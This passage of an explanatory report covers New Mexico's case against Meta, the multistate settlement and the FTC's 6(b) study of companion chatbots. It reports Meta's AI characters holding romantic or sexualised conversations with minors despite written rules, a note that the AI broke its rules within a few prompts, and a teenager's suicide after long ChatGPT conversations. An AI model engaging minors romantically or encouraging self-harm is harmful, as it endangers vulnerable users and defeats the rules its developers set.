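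Because the case was still in progress when the chatbots became a scandal, the state could investigate them through discovery. On 26 January 2026, a week before the trial, a court filing made some of Meta's internal messages public. Reuters reported that safety staff had objected in early 2024 to building companions capable of sexual and romantic interactions. It also reported that, according to the documents, Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to them. In March 2024 one employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI team had resisted and attributed the decision to Zuckerberg.

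Stone, Meta's spokesman, accused the state of choosing documents selectively. He said even those documents showed that Zuckerberg had directed that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage characters for romance.

The messages are the best public evidence on Hawley's question about who approved the rules, but only a partial answer. Zuckerberg wrote none of them, so they show only what his staff thought he had decided. They also concern access and parental controls, not the specific passages in the Content Risk Standards. Meta's reply and the state's account could both be true, because an executive could have forbidden explicit chats with teenagers while permitting romantic ones, which is roughly the distinction in the Standards. If that happened, the permission for romantic talk seems less likely to have been an accident. The messages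 also fit the Journal's report that Zuckerberg vetoed a proposal to limit companionship chatbots to older teens.

### The verdict and the ban on romantic chats

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes the trial's two phases. In the first, a jury heard the claims under the state's Unfair Practices Act. On 24 March 2026, after deliberating for less than a day, it found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each, a total of $375 million. The claims centred on Meta's social media platforms and what the company had told the public about their safety, so the verdict does not establish that the AI characters broke the law.

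In the second phase, which had no jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the whole public shares, such as public health. States have used the same theory against opioid companies. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people. In *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, Lubin (2026), who had been an expert witness for the state, called the ruling the first such finding against a social media platform.

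The order requires Meta to prohibit "romantic or sexualized" interactions between its chatbots and users under 18. Meta must also prohibit adults from prompting a chatbot to simulate such interactions with someone under 18, according to the fullest account of the ruling, by the advertising news site PPC Land (2026). The second requirement addresses the characters that posed as minors in the Journal's tests.

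Biedscheid criticised Meta's defence of the chatbots, noting that the company had spent much of the trial arguing that teenagers get around its safety tools and then "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using the chatbots as intended. His remark also weakens Meta's objection to the Journal that the newspaper's testers had manufactured the conversations. If Meta knew that teenagers routinely evade its safeguards, it should have expected some of them to push a chatbot as the reporters did.

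The ban is broader than the GUARD Act's criminal offence because it covers romance as well as sexually explicit conduct. It is narrower than that bill's ban on companions because teenagers could still use an AI character that avoided both subjects. Meta had adopted a similar written rule by September 2025, but it can change its own guidelines whenever it likes, whereas breaking a court order risks a finding of contempt. Meta must also report to the court and the state twice a year. Because the chatbots had been breaking Meta's written rules all along, how much the order improves on the earlier rule may depend on whether Meta can comply just by writing a prohibition or has to ensure that the chatbots follow it.

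It also depends on Meta knowing who is under 18. Biedscheid concluded that the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law on collecting data from children under 13, prevented him from ordering Meta to demand personal data from children, even to check their ages. But he ordered Meta to treat users as minors by default when it cannot estimate their age precisely. That could help with the weakness the Journal found, which was that the safeguards relied on the age on the account and not on what the user said.

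The order applies only to New Mexico, where about 195,000 people aged 13 to 17 used Instagram each month in early 2024. Biedscheid also excluded WhatsApp because it does not recommend content or people to its users. That reasoning suits a social media case better than one about chatbots, since a teenager can chat with Meta AI on WhatsApp much as on Instagram.

It is also unclear when the ban will have any effect. PBS reported in August that Meta had no deadline for introducing the new measures and planned to appeal. The obligations last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond to guarantee payment. As of December 2026, no public record shows that an appeals court has upheld or overturned the ban.

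An appeal could depend partly on how far a court may control what a product shows people. Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to a factory, the posts and advertisements to its goods, and the harm to children to pollution. He would order Meta to reduce the pollution but not to make different goods. He therefore refused to order changes to recommendation algorithms, infinite scroll or autoplay, partly because such orders might violate the First Amendment or Section 230. Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, described this as an attempt to "thread the needle". Meta could argue that a rule about what a chatbot may discuss also restricts content. The state would probably answer that courts can stop a company from offering sexual conversation to minors, but that answer is weaker for romantic talk that is not sexual.

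The ruling also leaves open whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's replies. Biedscheid rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the state was suing over the design of the platforms, not over what other people had posted. He did not need to decide who counts as the author of a chatbot's reply.

### The multistate settlement

Most other states settled. Their federal lawsuit, also filed in 2023, concerned compulsive use of Instagram and Facebook, children's data and misleading claims about safety. The trial began on 18 August 2026 with four states' claims, and on 26 August the parties filed a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order. PPC Land (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed it the same day. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement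 with Meta* (2026).

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 51 participants: 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The three states not listed are Florida, New Mexico and Texas. Texas reached a separate deal on the same day, which probably explains why some counts, including one of Meta's, reach 52.

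California's summary of the terms contains nothing on chatbots. On social media, the settlement is in some respects stricter than the New Mexico order:

| | New Mexico judgment | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | No romantic or sexualised interactions with minors | No term in California's summary |
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts it |
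| Overnight | No push notifications from 10pm to 7am, with exceptions | No use from midnight to 6am, unless a parent allows it |
| Oversight | Reports to the court and the state twice a year | Independent auditor |
| Money | $942 million, including the jury's penalty | Up to $17.1 billion |
| Timing | No deadline, and Meta plans to appeal | Six months for product changes |

Some of the settlement's terms could affect chatbots indirectly. Meta must get better at detecting users under 18, which would help it apply its own chatbot rules to the right people. It must also stop making false or misleading statements about its safety features. If those features include chatbot protections, a state could go back to court over a false claim about them. But a state could not use this term to punish Meta for a romantic chat it had never denied allowing.

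Torrez objected that the deal left out protections New Mexico had already won at trial, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. (The $18 billion appears to include Texas's money.) He has a point about chatbots, because a judge had shown three weeks earlier that a state could obtain a ban on romantic chats with minors, and there is no sign that the other states secured one.

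The case for the compromise is that its terms are certain and reach most of the country quickly. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, stressed that Meta would have to make the changes within months. New Mexico, by contrast, had waited more than two and a half years for its judgment and still faced an appeal. In their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), published by the Oregon Department of Justice, the parties told the court that they had negotiated for more than two years and that the relief addressed the violations in the complaint. The states had filed that complaint before AI Studio opened, so chatbots were never central to the negotiations. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, noted that no party to a settlement gets everything it wanted. These are reasonable arguments for the deal as a settlement about social media,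 but the deal gives parents worried about AI characters very little.

Whether those 51 attorneys general can still sue Meta over its chatbots' past conduct depends on the release. If it covers only the claims in the 2023 complaint, they probably can. If it extends to related harms to minors on Facebook and Instagram up to the date of the settlement, Meta could argue that they gave up claims over the conversations reported in 2025. Neither the lack of chatbot terms nor the age of the complaint settles the question. On the day of the settlement, Phil Weiser of Colorado, one of the leading attorneys general, said, "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern." Whitford and Miller (2026), who reported his remark in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expected the states to put more pressure on companies developing chatbots.

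## The FTC: compulsory questions to Meta, Instagram and five other companies

In September 2025, while the states were suing Meta mainly over social media, the FTC ordered Meta, Instagram and five other companies to answer a long list of questions about their chatbots. It used its power under Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act.

### How a 6(b) order works

The FTC uses 6(b) orders to study a market. Meta could legally ignore Hawley's letters, but a company that receives a 6(b) order must file a written report and hand over documents. If it doesn't, the FTC can go to federal court, according to *AI companion bots* (2025), a guide to the orders by the law firm DLA Piper. The company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel the order. A company official must swear to the answers, and the company risks penalties if it files a false report or none.

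The FTC still issues these orders to conduct a study. DLA Piper's guide explains that the FTC does not use the answers themselves for law enforcement, although they can influence which cases it brings later. The study usually results in a staff report with recommendations, often years afterwards. The FTC cannot use a 6(b) order to fine a company for what its product did or to make the company change the product.

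The public may also learn little about any one company. In the cover letter, commission secretary Tabor told recipients that the FTC would report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously, and would give ten days' notice before disclosing anything a company had marked confidential (Tabor, 2025). Under exceptions in the FTC Act, congressional committees can obtain confidential material, and so can state law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential. In principle, then, Hawley's subcommittee or an attorney general could ask the FTC for Meta's answers.

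### The September 2025 orders

On 10 September 2025 the FTC adopted a resolution authorising the study, and it announced the orders the next day. The vote was 3–0, and all three commissioners were Republicans. President Trump had removed the two Democrats earlier that year, as Tech Policy Press' *FTC opens inquiry into AI chatbots and their impact on children* noted.

The recipients were Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta Platforms, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC did not explain why it named Instagram separately from Meta, its owner. It may have been because the instructions did not require a company to collect information from separately incorporated subsidiaries unless it already had access to that information. The separate order covered information held by Instagram, the app on which the Journal's testers had registered as 13-year-olds. WhatsApp,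 also a subsidiary, did not receive an order, so the FTC depends on what Meta itself holds for information about chatbots there.

The companies had 45 days to reply. By default, the questions covered the period from 1 January 2022 until the company had fully complied. That period includes the launch of Meta's characters, the opening of AI Studio and the changes Meta made after the Reuters report. Some requests, including those on content rules and age checks, were not limited to that period. FTC staff could agree to narrow any request, so Meta may have had to produce less than the published text required.

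The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines an "AI companion product or service" broadly, as any program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment. Meta's AI characters qualify, and so does Meta AI, which the GUARD Act might not cover.

The FTC wanted many of the figures broken down by age: children, teens, all minors, young adults from 18 to 24, and everyone aged 25 or over. The last group is too wide to reveal much about older people. Rick Scott, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, who lead the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026), raised this with Ferguson in February. They pointed out that the commission had named the elderly as vulnerable in its resolution, and cited the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, the 76-year-old who had set out to meet one of Meta's characters.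 They asked the FTC to give a briefing and to consider widening the study.

### What the FTC asked about minors

The order contains 23 numbered requests. In request 7, the FTC asked each company to name every character available to users and say how it judged whether the character suited a given age. The company also had to list the 100 most popular characters in each age group for each year, ranked by number of users and by how often and how long people chatted with them. Meta's lists could show whether teenagers mostly used characters about sport and hobbies or ones like "Step Mom".

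Request 10 required each company to explain how it decided whether to allow sexually themed conversations, including with minors; how it trained its chatbots to handle them; and how common they were in each age group. The figures could help show how often such conversations happened, which the Journal's tests could not.

Better figures would be useful because the public ones were poor. According to The Washington Times (2025), Aura, which makes a parental monitoring app, reported two days before the FTC's announcement that sexual or romantic role-play was the most common use of companion chatbots among 10,000 users aged 13 to 17, at 36.4 percent. But teenagers whose parents monitor them may not be typical, and the figure is not specific to Meta's chatbots. Meta's own figures might count minors as adults if they had registered as adults. If Meta had never measured the problem, it could say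 so and explain why its answer was incomplete.

The FTC also asked how the companies built and tested their products. Request 11 covers the system prompts, or underlying instructions, for the 25 most popular characters in each age group. It also covers how much the company and the user each determined a character's profile and style, which is relevant to who counts as the author of a chatbot's replies under Section 230. Requests 12 to 14 cover testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and which safety measures the company considered but rejected, and why.

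Request 15 covers the rules on what chatbots may say and the process for approving new characters. Request 16 covers age checks, including what a company does when a user's account, messages or complaints indicate that the user is a minor. Meta's safeguards had failed on this point in the Journal's tests. In request 17, the FTC asked for the monthly number of complaints and for copies of many of them with identifying details removed. It also asked for records of concerns raised by the company's own staff.

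### What the order could reveal about Meta's romance rules

In request 15, the FTC required Meta to hand over all documents containing standards or guidelines on what its chatbots produce. These include the Content Risk Standards, which had let chatbots have romantic conversations with children. The FTC's definition of a document covers drafts and earlier versions, so Meta's answer should contain the text Reuters saw, the versions before it and the revised version that Meta declined to give Reuters.

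Request 10 covers the decision to allow such conversations. The FTC wanted a written account that included each important change, its date and the reason for it. For this request, however, Meta only had to provide documents "sufficient to show" how it made the decision, so it had some choice about what to send. The FTC also did not define "sexually themed". Meta might argue that a purely romantic chat does not count, although that argument would be hard to defend for a rule that permitted "sensual" conversations.

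In its order, the FTC asked for the job titles and qualifications, but not the names, of the people who mainly developed the content rules and of whoever approved each version of a chatbot for release. The names might still appear in the documents. Because Meta's lawyers were among those who approved the Standards, the company could withhold some discussions as privileged legal advice. It would have to list what it withheld and hand over any parts that were not privileged.

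Request 17 required Meta to produce all documents relating to concerns that employees or contractors had raised about harmful effects or parental controls, along with its analysis of those concerns and what it did in response. This includes chat messages and work-related material on employees' own devices. The request would cover the internal note saying that the AI would break its rules within a few prompts, and the March 2024 message about parental controls that New Mexico's lawsuit made public. A complete answer should give the FTC a fuller record than New Mexico's filing did, and make it easier to test Stone's complaint that the state had chosen documents selectively.

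### Why the commissioners wanted a study

The commissioners presented the study as a way to protect children without holding back the AI industry. In the FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies*, they said they must give AI "the room to innovate and reach its full potential" and that their interest in protecting consumers was greatest when those consumers were vulnerable. Chairman Andrew Ferguson called protecting children online and fostering innovation top priorities. He wanted to learn how companies were developing chatbots and protecting children. He also wanted the United States to remain a global leader in AI.

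In *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) began with President Trump's policy of strengthening American dominance in AI and removing unnecessary regulation. She then said she was concerned by reports of alarming interactions with young users, citing the Journal's report on Meta and one in The Washington Post. She also mentioned reports that companies might have ignored warnings from their own employees. She cited a speech from 22 April 2025, four days before the Journal published its report, to show that she had already encouraged the commission to carry out such a study.

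*Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) put more weight on the harm. It opened with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and quoted the rules from the Content Risk Standards. Meador called chatbots "products like any other", whose makers must obey consumer protection law. If later investigations showed that a company had broken the law, he wrote, the FTC "should not hesitate to act".

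Meador also argued that the study was essential because even experts often cannot explain why an AI model gives a particular answer. That is a good reason to study why chatbots encourage self-harm when their makers do not want them to. It is a less persuasive reason to study romantic chats on Meta's apps, because Meta's written rules allowed them, and asking who wrote those rules does not require understanding how a model works.

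### The unfinished report

Meta declined to comment on the inquiry to The Washington Times but pointed to the limits on teenagers' chats it had announced in August. In November 2025, after the original 45 days had passed, Ferguson said that responses were beginning to arrive (Hughes, 2025, *US FTC gets responses to chatbot survey as it prioritizes kids' privacy*).

He gave a fuller account in a June 2026 interview with the regulatory news service MLex (2026). He said the companies were cooperating and that he expected to publish the report "sometime next year", meaning 2027. He said 6(b) studies usually take about five years, and that the FTC had kept the number of companies small to finish sooner. He did not want to publish a report on an industry that had changed substantially since the study began.

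As of December 2026, the FTC has not published the report. Meanwhile, Meta has withdrawn its characters from teenagers, so parts of the report may describe products that minors can no longer use. The findings would still be relevant if Meta released the new version it has promised for teens.

"I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," Ferguson told MLex. He wanted first to understand how chatbots work and what consumers expect of them, then to bring cases under existing law on deception, unfairness and false advertising. In a deception case against Meta, the FTC might compare what the company told parents about safety, which request 9 covers, with its internal rules and test results. Ferguson's FTC had already shown some reluctance to regulate AI through enforcement. In December 2025 it set aside an order that the previous administration had obtained against Rytr, an AI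 writing tool that people had used to generate fake reviews, because it thought the complaint unduly burdened innovation.

The chatbot study is separate from the FTC's investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. The agency confirmed that investigation in September 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

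### Whether the study is too slow or goes too far

The consumer group Public Citizen called the inquiry "urgently needed" in *FTC's AI Chatbots Investigation Must Be Catalyst for Stronger, Enforceable Guardrails*, but said it had to lead to enforceable rules because companies' voluntary promises were not enough. The study's timetable makes this concern more serious, since parents will have waited well over a year if the report appears in 2027. Confidentiality may also prevent the FTC from telling them what it learned about Meta in particular.

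Ferguson answers that lawmakers need evidence because the debate has relied mostly on anecdotes and a few prominent cases. That is a reasonable defence for asking how common sexual conversations are, since only the companies are likely to have the data. The study also has not stopped states from acting. By June 2026, at least seven had passed specific restrictions on how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex.

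But the need for better statistics was no reason to delay investigating Meta's conduct. The FTC could have studied the wider market while opening an ordinary investigation into whether Meta had misled parents, given what the company had already admitted about the Standards. The FTC has not announced such an investigation into the AI characters, though it may have opened one privately.

Other critics worry about too much regulation. The day after the announcement, Reason's *Lawmakers want to shield kids from AI chatbots* (2025) argued that restricting minors' access could cut some of them off from mental health help. Ambrose later warned policymakers against a "moral panic" and favoured safeguards aimed at documented harms. Neither argument is a strong objection to the study, which restricts nobody's access. Data on how teenagers use chatbots could help show which uses are beneficial.

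The sharpest accusations of overreach concern a separate FTC proposal, made in July 2026, to treat it as likely deception when AI developers steer a chatbot's answers, without telling users, towards goals those users do not expect. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) argued that a developer's choices about what its chatbot says are a form of editing, which the First Amendment protects. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, told the FTC that a single regulator could still burden innovation and expression.

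Their objections would matter more to the study if the FTC later used its findings to dictate what chatbots may say. Ferguson's plan to rely on established deception law reduces that risk, since a company's claim to parents that its chatbot is safe for teenagers can be factually false. For now, the main burden on the companies is answering the study, which could take considerable work because request 17 alone covers several years of complaints and every document about staff concerns.
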